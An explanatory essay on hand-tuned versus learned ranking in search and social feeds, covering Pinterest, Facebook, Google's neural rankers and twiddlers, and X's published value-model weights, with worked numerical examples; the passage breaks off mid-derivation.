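In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers hold their understanding of a program in their heads and can't fully write it down. He called this understanding a theory. Programmers who have it can explain how the program relates to the world, justify each part, and see how best to fit in a change.

Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group wrote it, and a second group set out to extend it with the full code, long design notes and personal advice from the first. But in several major cases, the second group overlooked facilities that the notes discussed at length and proposed patches that would have wrecked the design. The original programmers spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other people later took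 over the extended compiler without the original group's help. After about ten years, the compiler's original structure was still visible, but additions had made that structure useless.

His other example is a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time since the design stage, and they relied almost entirely on the annotated code and their own knowledge. Programmers at the sites that ran the system had documentation and guidance, but they regularly got stuck on problems the first group could easily solve.

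Naur says a program dies when its team dissolves, even if it keeps running, and that reviving it from documents alone is "strictly impossible". Two cases can't support so strong a conclusion. A ranking formula is also easier to revive than a compiler in one respect, because a newcomer can change any constant and measure the effect. If the engineer who set the threshold of 50 links in the puncture formula has left, a successor can try 40 and ask raters to compare the results. But the first engineer may have chosen 50 to hold back a group of sites that traded links until each had about 45. A threshold of 40 would raise the link credit of those sites from 0.15 to 0.25, and the ratings would hardly change if few of the test queries involved them.

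Learned systems depend on people's memories too. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Martin Zinkevich's guide to Google's practices, advises teams to know who maintains each group of features and to pass on that person's knowledge before they leave. So staff turnover can't explain why a learned ranker would be harder to understand than a hand-tuned one.

### When a formula gets too complicated

Google's search team avoided machine learning because it wanted to be able to repair its ranking, but Zinkevich argues that machine learning is easier to maintain. He tells engineers to begin with a simple heuristic, such as ranking apps by number of installs, which he estimates will give roughly half the improvement of a learned model. He says they should switch to machine learning once they have data and the rules start to multiply, because "A complex heuristic is unmaintainable".

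Zinkevich reasons that a team must keep updating its ranking whichever method it uses, and that a learned model is easier to update. Many teams launch a new model every quarter or more often. When engineers add a signal to a hand-tuned formula, they may have to reconsider all the old weights, whereas a training algorithm resets them together. Zinkevich doesn't want teams to throw the old rules away, since they contain much of what engineers know about the problem. For example, an old relevance score can become a feature of the new model.

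Zinkevich gives no figures for maintenance work, and a system that is easy to update may still be hard to understand. He warns that silent failures are more common in learned systems, because a model adjusts to bad data and gets worse only gradually. Google's app store once used a table that was six months out of date, and refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%.

In *Do Search Engine Algorithms Get More Complicated Over Time?*, Dandekar accepts the same rule of thumb. He expects a search engine's complexity to rise as engineers add heuristics, fall when they replace some of those heuristics with machine learning or remove features, and then rise again. Dandekar worked on Bing, so his account of Google is partly guesswork.

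Counting the ways in which signals can interact helps to explain the rise. Each of n signals can pair with n − 1 others, and halving the product avoids counting any pair twice:

pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

| Signals | Possible pairs | Time to study them at one pair per working day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | about 9 months |
| 200 | 19,900 | about 80 years |

A system with 200 signals has 19,900 pairs of signals, about 105 times as many as a system with 20. Most of these pairs probably don't matter much, but engineers can't know in advance which ones they can ignore. In a plain weighted sum, changing one weight alters a page's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the other signals, but those signals still affect whether the page overtakes its neighbour and what the best value for the weight is.

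### Five weights at Pinterest

Pinterest, a site where people save images called pins to collections called boards, ran into trouble with only five hand-set weights. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (Liu, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) describes three years of work on the feature that suggests pins similar to the one a user is viewing. Two engineers built the first version in three weeks. It found pins that appeared on the same boards as the viewed pin and scored them on rough matches of text and category. The engineers tuned the score by looking at example results. The feature later drove over 40% of all saves on Pinterest.

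The team then added Memboost, a component that remembers how people responded to each suggestion. It compares the number of clicks, long clicks, close-up views and saves with the number to be expected from the suggestion's position on the page. The system added the result to the existing score:

final score = score + γ × Memboost

Engineers used A/B tests to set γ and the weights of the four actions, but the values suited only the system they were tested on. Suppose two pins have scores of 0.6 and 0.5, Memboost values of 0 and 0.5, and a γ of 0.4. Their final scores are 0.6 and 0.7, so the second pin ranks higher. If a new ranker scores the same pins 6 and 5 and γ stays the same, the final scores become 6 and 5.2, and the first pin ranks higher.

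Multiplying γ by ten would fix this made-up example. A real new ranker also changes the order of the pins and the gaps between them, so the engineers had to run new A/B tests, which took days or weeks. They eventually made Memboost's counts features of a learned ranker, so that training reset their weights along with all the others.

Memboost was simple enough for any engineer to understand, but it made the effects of other changes harder to measure. It could put popular pins back after the rest of the system had dropped them, so an experiment that harmed the results might not look harmful. It could also store pins that did well in an experiment and show them to the control group.

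Liu and colleagues report that their first learned ranker, a weighted sum that began with nine features, made users over 30% more likely to save and click on results. The earlier system had no separate ranking stage, so this result doesn't show how much a learned ranker improves on a carefully tuned formula. The engineers still had to write interactions between features by hand, such as a feature for an art image suggested beside another art image. This took so long that they switched to boosted trees, which find interactions automatically. The learned ranker then introduced entanglement and its own feedback loop.

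### Twenty components at Facebook

*piRank* (Liao, 2022) describes a ranking score for Facebook Search that is a weighted sum of components. Some, such as text match, language and the searcher's social connections, apply to every query. Others count only to the extent that the query seems to have a particular purpose, such as finding a friend. Several components are learned models, but engineers chose how to combine them.

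A search for a video publisher such as "5-minute crafts" used to return low-quality videos with matching words. The team added a component that checked whether a video came from the publisher, and the rate of good clicks (clicks that lead to something more, such as a comment or time spent watching) rose by 0.43%. A few weeks later the team revised the component to take good clicks into account, which kept videos on Taylor Swift's official page from dominating the results. The revision raised the rate by another 1.5%.

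Facebook's weights also went out of date. When engineers retrained the relevance model on newer ratings, its scores shifted and they had to adjust its weight. By the time the formula had around 20 components, Liao considered it impractical to tune all the weights by hand. Testing only three values for each would require 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. An automatic search found weights that raised the good click rate by 1.23%. The engineers had missed this better combination even though they knew what every component did.

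### Reading one part at a time

Even so, an engineer can find out why one video ranks below another without keeping 190 pairs in mind. Suppose the lower video is 0.05 ahead on text match, 0.25 behind on predicted engagement and 0.10 behind on language. These differences add up to the whole gap of 0.30, so the engineer knows to look at engagement and language. Liao says such checks make piRank easy to debug. Yahoo's boosted trees also give contributions that add up exactly, but there are 2,400 of them and none has a name like "language".

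This defence works best for weighted sums, because each part adds its own amount to the total. In Minsky's program, one rule can decide whether another runs, and someone who reads them separately will miss that. Facebook's engagement component may be a neural network, in which case the engineer can see that it gave a low score but not why.

Engineers may also be able to read a weight without being able to say why it has that value. If an automatic search set the weight on language, an engineer can look it up and use it to explain any result, but can justify it only by saying that it scored well. Facebook's team also wrote about 200 checks, covering some 80% of search traffic. One requires a search for a friend's name to return that friend's profile first. The engineers would have had little use for these checks if they could have predicted the formula's behaviour by reading it.

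### What there was to lose

Companies that switched to learned models had the most to lose in their ability to explain individual results. Even in a hand-tuned system with 200 signals, an engineer could list the reasons one page ranked above another. The engineer might not know why a constant had its value, especially if the person who chose it had left.

Even with hand-tuned systems, engineers had a limited ability to predict the effects of changes. They could calculate a page's new score exactly but couldn't tell whether users would prefer the new order, so Google, Pinterest and Facebook all ran experiments. By moving to learned models, engineers could lose guarantees, such as that an extra link would never lower a page's score.

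Being able to repair faults was valuable, but repairs became harder as formulas grew. Facebook's team could easily revise the publisher rule because it was a separate component, while Pinterest's five weights needed new tests whenever the ranker changed. A learned ranker should be compared with the formula the company would have by now, after years of further patches, rather than the tidy one it began with. By that standard, the loss is probably smaller than Google's early search engineers feared, though silent failures make it larger.

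Engineers had little ability to predict how hand-tuned systems would behave on unfamiliar inputs. Google's engineers, for example, didn't anticipate content farms. At best, the engineer who wrote a formula could say how far any one signal could move a page in the rankings, but not which publishers would exploit it.

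## How much of Google's ranking is still built by hand?

Google's search engineers worried that they couldn't fix their ranking if it relied on machine learning, but since 2015 they have added several neural networks to it. They continued to compute the final score with functions they designed themselves, according to Pandu Nayak's testimony in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)* (2023). How much of the ranking those functions still control depends on what the networks do and on what Google's engineers mean by "hand-crafted".

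### Three neural networks

RankBrain, the first of these, uses the text of a query and a page to score the page's relevance. It relies on embeddings, which turn each word into a list of numbers (128, for instance) that serve as the coordinates of a point in space. Training puts words with related meanings close together. In Nayak's example, "dolphin" lies near "porpoise", a little further from "SeaWorld" and a long way from "Paris". If a page suits one query, RankBrain can therefore also give it a good score for the same query with a synonym in place of one word. But RankBrain ignores word order, so it treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike.

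DeepRank doesn't have this weakness. Google built it from BERT, a 2018 language model that represents each word as a set of numbers and adjusts them according to the surrounding words. In "the animal didn't cross the road because it was tired", BERT gives "it" numbers close to those for "animal". If the sentence ends with "too wide" instead, the numbers for "it" are close to those for "road". Nayak showed the court the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy". Google used to return a page about filling prescriptions, but with DeepRank it returned one about whether a friend or relative may collect them.

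RankEmbed works earlier, at the retrieval stage. It places whole queries and whole pages in the same space, then fetches the pages nearest to the query. It is very fast because Google can compute the pages' positions in advance. Google later improved RankEmbed with MUM, a language model with about a thousand times as many parameters as BERT. MUM contributed to about 90 launches across search in one year.

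RankBrain ran much later in the process. Nayak agreed under cross-examination that it took too many resources to run on hundreds of pages (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). Google applied it only to the top 20 or 30, where RankBrain could adjust the scores. Older algorithms had already chosen most of those pages.

### "A modicum of control"

The judge, Amit Mehta, asked Nayak how these models fit together and whether each new one replaced the last. Nayak answered that Google didn't turn the whole ranking over to them, because deep learning systems are much harder to understand. Google's ranking functions took the models' outputs as additional signals and balanced them against one another and against older signals such as page quality. This left the engineers "a modicum of control" and some understanding of what was happening.

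Google's engineers had written much the same for their colleagues in 2019. On one slide, they said the company was not turning ranking entirely over to deep learning, because deep learning was "still a black box", and they mentioned "various protections to limit model".

The slide didn't describe those protections, but a simple one would be to cap a model's influence. Suppose the older signals give a cycling club's repair guide a score of 0.80 and a content farm 0.40, and engineers let DeepRank add at most 0.25. Even if DeepRank added the full 0.25 to the farm's score and nothing to the guide's, the guide would rank higher, by 0.80 to 0.65. An engineer would know this without understanding anything inside DeepRank. But if the farm had started at 0.60, the same boost would put it ahead, by 0.85 to 0.80.

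A cap like this protects users from the worst errors but still leaves many decisions to the model. Pages that reach the last stage have already done well on the older signals, so their scores are probably close, and a small addition can reorder them. These are also the results people see. Google hasn't published the weights, so nobody outside the company can say how often the neural networks determine the order of the first ten results. The size of the improvements suggests that they often do. Nayak called DeepRank the largest single improvement to search since RankBrain.

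Nayak also acknowledged that he could say little about how DeepRank works. An internal newsletter had distinguished understanding language from knowing facts about the world, and a government lawyer asked whether DeepRank did only the first. Nayak suspected that it had learned some of both, but said he would be "hard-pressed" to give "a crisp statement". He answered "Exactly" when the lawyer suggested the phrase "the black box".

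### Curves, thresholds and regressions

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes of a February 2025 interview, Hyung-Jin Kim, the founder of Google's page-quality team, said that almost every signal apart from RankBrain and DeepRank was hand-crafted, so that if anything broke, Google would know what to fix. He thought Microsoft's engineers struggled to find which part of a learned function needed repair, and that deep learning had made this harder.

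Kim's engineers usually give each signal a sigmoid curve, like the one for links in the puncture formula. One of Google's basic signals is how long people stay on a page before they return to the results. Suppose raters approve of 27% of the pages where visitors typically stay ten seconds, 50% at 20 seconds and 73% at 30 seconds. This curve fits all three figures:

signal = σ((seconds − 20) / 10)

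An engineer could read the threshold of 20 off a graph, or a regression could find it. Kim counted both methods as hand-crafting. Most signals use regression, so an algorithm sets many of the constants in Google's "hand-crafted" ranking.

People still choose the curve's shape, so an engineer can see that a five-minute visit counts barely more than a one-minute visit (1.00 against 0.98). A site therefore gains little by keeping readers longer than a minute. The engineer can also make exceptions. Somebody looking for a phone number may leave satisfied after five seconds, and a lower threshold for such queries would count that visit as a success. Kim said Google could change how a signal treats unusual cases, for example after criticism in the media, but that finding the right limits was difficult.

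Kim's phrase "almost every signal" refers to the number of signals people designed, and a few learned signals can still have a large effect. The phrase may also slightly overstate that number. In notes of an interview with Nayak the month before, the U.S. Department of Justice lists RankEmbed among Google's main signals trained with language models, but Kim didn't name it as an exception.

Google had reasons to stress human skill. Mehta had ruled in 2024 that the company illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and both interviews took place while the court was considering remedies, some of which would have made Google share data with competitors. Google's lawyers and an expert, Professor James Allan, took part. Kim described one component after another as hard to develop but easy for a rival to copy from Google's data, which would help Google argue against sharing it. The notes are summaries,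 so the wording may not be Kim's.

The 2019 slide is better evidence on this point, because Google's engineers wrote it for each other before the government sued. It confirms that they deliberately limited deep learning, but not that Kim was right to say "almost every".

Kim thought hand-crafted signals gave Google a big advantage over Bing. Nayak testified that Google scored well above Bing, by three to four points on Google's own quality scale. But he also testified that Google had indexed many useful pages that Bing lacked, especially for rare queries. The gap therefore doesn't show that hand-crafted signals work better than learned ones.

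### Topicality, quality and remembered clicks

Kim grouped the main hand-crafted signals by what they measure. Topicality is how well a page fits the query. It combines at least three basic signals: the text of links to the page, the words on the page, and the time people spend there after clicking. Kim said the formula was in constant development until about 2020 and had changed less since.

The quality score measures how much Google trusts a page. It is mostly the same for every query and depends largely on the site. PageRank, Google's original link signal, is now one of its inputs, and Kim described PageRank as a distance from a known good source. Some queries change the score. For example, a reliable but general site may score lower when somebody wants narrow technical information.

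Nayak described Navboost, Google's best-known click signal, as a lookup table that contains counts of what people did with each page after each query. It is neither a formula of this kind nor a neural network. The table covers the past 13 months and has separate sections for different places and for phones and desktop computers. The sections matter because the same words can mean different things. An internal newsletter from 2014 gave the example of "Norton Pub". People at desktop computers usually wanted the Norton publishing company, while people on phones wanted a pub. Many phone users had clicked on one in Rochester, New York, which was a poor result for anyone who lived elsewhere.

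An engineer who wonders why the Rochester pub ranks so high can look up the row in the table and see the clicks. No engineer wrote those counts, though, and the table has none for a query that nobody has tried. RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed also learn from clicks, but they estimate scores for queries and pages that have no clicks. This makes them more useful on rare queries, but their scores are harder to trace because no particular set of clicks explains them.

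During his January interview, Nayak opened a debugging window that lets an engineer compare two results signal by signal. When he typed "james allan umass", the window also showed how Google had expanded the query, for instance by treating "umass" as University of Massachusetts. Google combines more than 100 raw signals into a smaller number of top-level signals, each a weighted sum of the raw signals' logarithms.

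Logarithms make such comparisons easier. Suppose a top-level signal is 0.6 × ln(a) + 0.4 × ln(b), where a and b are two raw signals. Doubling a adds 0.6 × ln(2), or about 0.416, whatever the value of b. If one page has twice as much of a as its rival but only a quarter as much of b, it gains 0.416 and loses 0.555, so the engineer can see that it is 0.139 behind because of b.

### Splitting a model's score into parts

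This kind of comparison fails when the difference lies in DeepRank, because a single relevance score doesn't show what produced it. Google has tried to work around this. Nayak said its engineers found that they could break DeepRank's output into signals resembling the traditional ones, and that results improved when they combined these predicted signals with the originals. eDeepRank, the newer system that Kim mentioned, has the same aim.

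Neither set of notes explains how the split works, but a hypothetical example shows how it could help. If a model gives a page a single score of 0.5 for overall relevance, an engineer can do little with it. If the system instead predicts 0.9 for the match with the query and 0.2 for trustworthiness, the engineer knows to check trustworthiness and can compare the 0.2 with Google's own quality score. If the quality score is high, one of the two is probably wrong.

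The engineer still wouldn't know why the network predicted 0.2. Splitting the model into readable parts may also leave out some of what makes it accurate, since some of what a network learns may not fit any traditional category. Google has published no figures on how much of DeepRank's output the readable parts reproduce. It is encouraging that the combination improved results, because it means Google didn't have to give up quality for readability.

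### What the leaks name

Some evidence about Google's ranking comes from documentation that leaked in 2024, which names a large number of data fields. *Google leak* (Olivier, 2024), an article for the French search agency Resoneo, describes many of them. They include a score for original content, a counterpart of PageRank for whole sites, a demotion based on poor clicks, and another for sites whose web address exactly matches a popular search. These names fit Kim's account of signals that people designed one at a time.

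Field names don't show how much a signal matters or whether Google still uses it. The documentation still referred to a web directory that closed in 2017. Kim pointed out that the leaked documents contain the part of the system that is easiest to guess but lack the curves and thresholds, which took years to tune.

An earlier leak, from 2019, included a 2018 internal guide to twiddlers, Google's name for small programs that rearrange results after the main scoring. The main ranking scores each page separately, whereas a twiddler works on the whole ordered list and can deal with problems that appear only there, such as five results from the same site. Olivier quotes the guide at length. One twiddler puts an official page first when somebody searches for its owner's exact name. Others remove results with no text to display, or keep an original video above later copies.

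Twiddlers run in two rounds. The first round works on several hundred results that contain little more than scores. The system then reorders the list, fetches descriptions for the top results, and runs the second round on those. If the second round removes too many, the system fetches more.

More than 65 twiddlers were active in one part of Google search in 2018. According to the guide, letting them depend on each other would cause "unmanageable complexity", so each twiddler makes its recommendations without information about the rest, and a shared framework reconciles them. This is a sensible design because an engineer can write or delete one twiddler without studying the others.

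However, it doesn't prevent the effects from combining. Suppose three pages about mending punctures have scores of 0.80 (the club's guide), 0.74 (a magazine article) and 0.70 (a new official notice). One twiddler raises the scores of fresh pages by 10%. Another lowers the scores of pages the user has already seen by 10%, and the user has seen the club's guide.

| Twiddlers running | Club's guide | Magazine article | Official notice | First result |
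|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | Guide |
| Freshness only | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 | Guide |
| Already seen only | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.70 | Article |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 | Notice |

Neither twiddler puts the notice first when it runs alone. The engineer who wrote each one could understand it fully and still be surprised by the result. Real cases will be more complicated than this one, because Google's framework has its own rules for settling conflicts.

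In November 2026 Olivier de Segonzac of Resoneo published a list of 120 twiddlers for web pages, images and video. *Long List Of Google Twiddlers For Re-Ranking Search Results* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces the names, including "Freshness", "View demotion on repeat queries", "Crime demotion", "Revenge porn filter" and "YouTube clickbait". According to *Google classe les pages, puis les reclasse avec ses Twiddlers* (Position Zéro, 2026), 111 of the 120 had no known match in the 2018 guide or the 2024 leak.

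The list suggests that Google's engineers still handle many specific problems with separate programs, each of which they can adjust or switch off on its own. Not all of the 120 twiddlers are hand-written rules, though, since the list includes RankBrain, which is a neural network. RankBrain's presence there also fits Nayak's account, in which it adjusts the scores of the top 20 or 30 results. In 2024, Olivier had placed it before the main scoring stage, but outsiders who work from names and fragments can easily get the order of the parts wrong. We also can't tell from the list whether Google now depends on twiddlers more than it did in 2018, because the earlier figure covered only one part of search.

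### Language models in a larger role

Nayak's 2023 testimony describes learned models as inputs to a system that people designed. By January 2025 he was saying that Google was rethinking its search software from the ground up, with language models having a more prominent role in retrieving, ranking and displaying results. One concern was the computing time these models need.

Some of this has already reached users. Google's Gemini app can base its answers on web pages found by FastSearch, a product that Nayak cited as evidence of RankEmbed's quality. In AI Mode, Google's conversational search, a Gemini model splits a question into several searches (called fan-out) and writes one answer from the results. Position Zéro reports that Resoneo's list includes a twiddler for the fan-out plan and a filter still named after Bard, Gemini's predecessor. So twiddlers may now also work on searches that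 a language model plans, though the names alone don't prove it.

In AI Mode, engineers can still check why one page ranked above another in each of the separate searches. But a reader may also want to know why Gemini's answer relied on the third page and left out the first, and engineers can't tell that from a table of signal scores.

Researchers at Google DeepMind and two universities have explored a more radical change. Rozonoyer, You and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Ranking*, begin with a limit on dual encoders, the family of models to which RankEmbed belongs. A dual encoder gives each query and each document a position with n coordinates and ranks the documents by their distance from the query. They prove that it can't produce every possible order of k documents if

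n < ln(k!) / (2 ln k)

There are k! ways to order k documents, but k points in a space with n dimensions allow at most k^(2n) different orders by distance. To be able to produce every order of 100 documents, a dual encoder therefore needs at least 40 dimensions, and for 1,000 documents it needs at least 428. Real search engines don't need every possible order, so a smaller model may do well enough, but the limit helps to explain why companies usually add a second, slower model to rank the documents a dual encoder retrieves.

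Like Yandex Music's model, an autoregressive ranker instead generates codes, building each one piece by piece. A document's probability is the product of the probabilities of the pieces in its code. If the two pieces of one document's code have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and those of another's have 0.3 and 0.9, the first document ranks higher, with a probability of 0.30 against 0.27. Rozonoyer and colleagues prove that an idealised model of this kind can rank any number of documents in any order without growing wider.

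This is research, and Google may not run search this way. The experiments used WordNet, a database of English words, and a set of shopping queries. The researchers listed the candidate documents in the model's prompt, so some other method would first have to choose them from the whole web. If Google adopted such a ranker for the final order, its engineers would see 0.30 against 0.27 but have no named signals to compare. They could still apply twiddlers afterwards.

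### The four tests at Google

Google's engineers can explain many individual results because the debugging window shows which top-level signals separate two pages. They can trace a difference in link text or quality down to the raw signals, but they can't trace a difference in DeepRank any further unless eDeepRank splits the score into useful parts.

Engineers are much less able to predict the effect of a change, even to a component as simple as Navboost. In 2017 Google considered cutting the click history Navboost uses from 18 months to 13. The engineers knew which clicks would be dropped, but not whether users would get worse results. They compared the old and new versions on random traffic, had raters judge them side by side, and mixed results from both versions in live searches to see which ones people clicked. They found no meaningful loss of quality and made the change.

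Such tests now take so little work that engineers rarely need to predict the results. Google keeps sets of about 15,000 queries for which raters have already graded the results. To test an idea, an engineer runs it on one of these sets, and raters grade only the pages that weren't in the earlier results. Engineers ran 616,386 of these experiments in a year, according to a chart Google showed the court. An engineer who can try ideas this quickly may learn a lot about which changes work without learning why.

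Google has most carefully protected its ability to fix bad results, and the public evidence for that ability comes mainly from stories told by its own staff. In one, journalists had reported that a search for "did the Holocaust occur" returned a Holocaust denier's page at the top. Nayak said that Google then changed its ranking so that reliable pages came first, but he didn't say how long this took or which other results changed. The separate signals and twiddlers should make such fixes easier, since engineers can change one without retraining a large network.

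People still have to notice faults in Google's ranking. In November 2026 Google opened a public page where website owners can report problems after a ranking update. *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles* (Schwartz, 2026) explains that the reports help engineers find faults that affect many sites and are not appeals for individual sites.

Google's engineers have the most trouble predicting how learned models will behave on unfamiliar queries, and their statements about RankEmbed reflect that uncertainty. In 2023 Nayak testified that RankEmbed retrieved great documents, particularly for rare queries. According to the notes of his January 2025 interview, it does well on common queries but can perform poorly on rare ones. These statements could both be true, since in 2023 he was describing what RankEmbed added to word matching, while in 2025 he may have meant its results when it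 works alone. Google had kept word matching as its main method of retrieval, and RankEmbed contributed only a few extra pages, so word matching could still supply the right page if RankEmbed failed on a strange query.

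## Do hand-set weights keep owners in charge of feeds and video rankings?

Google's search engineers still design many signals by hand, but on social feeds and video sites, people often write only the last step of the ranking. A learned model predicts how a user will respond to each item, such as by liking it, replying to it, continuing to watch or reporting it. A short formula, called a value model, then combines these predictions into one score. Employees set the formula's weights, so a company can argue that it decides what its feed is for, even if nobody understands how the prediction model works.

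### Two posts and two sets of weights

The usual value model is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take the action after seeing the post. Unwelcome actions, such as reporting a post, get negative weights.

Suppose a user who follows cycling accounts could see either a photo of a restored bicycle or a question about helmet laws.

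| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if both weights are 1 | Score if the reply weight is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 12% | 1% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Question | 6% | 3% | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The photo leads by six percentage points on likes, and the question leads by two on replies, so the question ranks first once a reply counts for more than three likes. An employee can make that change by editing one number, without changing the model's predictions.

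### The weights at Facebook, Twitter and YouTube

Some of the best-documented weights come from leaks. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) cites internal documents showing that Facebook gave emoji reactions such as "love" and "wow" five times the weight of a like. In 2018 Facebook gave more weight to comments and reshares to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. A post that people were likely to discuss could then outrank one that they would only like, as in the table above. A leaked TikTok formula is also a weighted sum of predicted likes, comments, plays and playing time.

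Twitter published its weights in March 2023. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an analysis of the code, lists 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* lists about 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with and about −369 for a report. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that Twitter had already updated the weights file once since releasing it.

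YouTube's engineers described a similar design in 2019. One neural network predicted several kinds of behaviour, including clicks, watch time and likes, and the engineers hand-tuned the weights that combined these predictions. Milli and colleagues report that product and engineering staff typically choose such weights together, using A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement.

Some newer kinds of model still use hand-set weights. *ReAlign* (Yan and Li, 2026) describes a system from Intuit Credit Karma, a personal finance company, that generates a whole ordered list of recommendations instead of scoring items one at a time. The system still values each item with "manually specified" business weights. Yan and Li have tested it only on past data.

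### X publishes its formula, then its weights

X, formerly Twitter, relies on a learned model for more of its ranking than most companies do. In January 2026 it published the code for its default feed, "For You", which ranks posts with a transformer called Phoenix. The repository's README, updated on May 15, repeats the claim that the company has removed every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics (X, 2026). Twitter's old ranker used hundreds of such features. Phoenix instead receives a record of what the user has liked, replied to and shared, and training determines what that record implies about a new post.

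Yet X still calculates the final score as a weighted sum. The May README lists 15 predicted actions, from liking a post to reporting it. Wanted actions have positive weights and unwanted ones have negative weights, but the README doesn't give the values. When X first released the code, heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* pointed out that readers could see the system's structure but not how it valued different content.

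Outsiders who know only the signs of the weights can still infer a little. If one post has a higher chance of every wanted action and a lower chance of every unwanted one, it ranks first whatever the sizes of the weights. The photo and the question each lead on one action, so their order depends on those sizes. Someone who knew all four predictions could work out that the order depended on whether a reply counted for more than three likes, but not which post X would show first.

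Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) reported that X added the working weights on August 13, 2026. Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for a report. With the weights for likes and replies, the photo scores 0.11 and the question scores 0.18.

The August code also contains many other constants that people chose. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the code, the system makes up to five adjustments after the sum. One multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. Another reduces the scores of an author's later posts in the same batch. The published values fit this formula for an author's nth post:

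multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^(n − 1)

An author's first post in a batch keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%. If a stranger wrote the helmet question and it is that person's second post in the batch, its score falls to 0.18 × 0.75 × 0.625, or 0.084, and the photo returns to first place. The other adjustments compress the scores of posts with more predicted harm than benefit, lift one little-seen post from a small account, and replace posts that are too similar. X's engineers still shape the feed with a good number of hand-made rules, though they may have removed hand-made inputs.

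Owners can also make exceptions. If two people follow each other, the reply weight for their original posts rises from 5 to 20. This adds 0.45 to the score of a friend's post with a 3% chance of a reply, but only 0.015 if the chance is 0.1%. The rule therefore mainly favours friends whom the model expects the user to answer.

X said it wanted people to be able to work out for themselves "why they see particular content" (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). Its head of product, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch that outsiders could even run the ranker themselves (Slashdot, *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*). But X didn't release the trained parameters of the live model, according to the anonymous guide *What's missing* (2026). The model that anyone could download in May was a miniature with two layers. *What can we learn from Twitter's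 open source algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, had already argued in 2023 that code reveals little without the parameters and the data. Outsiders also can't confirm that X's servers run the published code.

### What a weight of 20 means

The weights in the August code multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of what other people have done. Some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The large weight on reports does make the score sensitive to small changes in the predicted chance of a report. If that chance rises by 0.1 percentage points, the score falls by 0.234, and the predicted chance of a like would have to rise by 47 points to make up for it.

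X's programmers explain in a comment beside the weights that each one reflects how often people take the action as well as how much the company values it. Common actions need little amplification, while the probabilities of rare ones are so small that they would disappear from the sum without a large weight. How much an action affects the order therefore depends on its weight and on how much its predictions differ between posts. Here are X's weights with invented differences:

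| Action | Weight | Typical difference between two posts | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5 percentage points | 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 1 point | 0.050 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.05 points | 0.010 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01 points | −0.023 |

Copying a link has 40 times the weight of a like, but in this example it changes the score less than half as much. X's engineers can measure the real differences from their logs. Outsiders have the weights but not the predictions, so they can't tell which action affects the feed most.

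For the same reason, the 2023 and 2026 weights aren't directly comparable. A reply used to have 27 times the weight of a like and now has ten times. This could be because X cares less about replies than Twitter did or because Phoenix predicts higher probabilities for replies than the old model did, and the published files are consistent with either explanation.

### The argument for control

An owner can defend this division of labour without claiming to understand the transformer. The model predicts how likely a person is to reply, and the company can check those predictions against what people do. How much a reply should count depends on what the company wants, so people should decide that, in a form that others can read. Milli and colleagues think designers prefer simple weights partly because they are easier to interpret than automated alternatives. Zhou, He and colleagues at Pinterest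 similarly note in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) that a weighted sum is easy to debug and that the company can change it without retraining the ranker.

X's weights help engineers explain a single result, as Facebook's search formula does. The helmet question leads the photo by 0.07 because it is 0.10 ahead on replies and 0.03 behind on likes. X also designed Phoenix to make predictions for each post independently of the others in its batch, so an engineer can examine one post on its own. But engineers can't use either formula to find out why a neural network made a particular prediction.

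Under strict conditions, engineers can also predict the direction of a change. If the predictions and the available posts stay the same, raising the reply weight can't reduce the total number of replies predicted for the selected posts. A selection with fewer predicted replies would gain less from the higher weight than the old selection would. Because it scored no higher than the old selection under the old weights, it would now score lower, and the formula wouldn't pick it.

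This guarantee applies to predicted replies, not real ones, and adjustments after the sum can break it. It also doesn't determine the size of the effect, which depends on how close the posts' scores are.

### Value, noise and strategy

Even an owner who knows exactly what a feed is for has trouble translating that purpose into weights. Milli and colleagues study the problem with a model of one user and two producers, such as news sites or video makers, who compete for first place. The user would, on reflection, value one producer's item more. The prediction for each action is the sum of the item's true value, the user's own tendency to take that action, random error, and the effect of anything the producer has done to encourage the action artificially.

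An action is "value-faithful" if its predicted probability is clearly higher for the better item. Likes usually do better than clicks in this respect. But an action can be a good sign of value and still be hard to predict, for instance because it is rare and the model has seen few examples. Leaving manipulation aside, Milli and colleagues prove that the best weights for the user are proportional to

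value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction error

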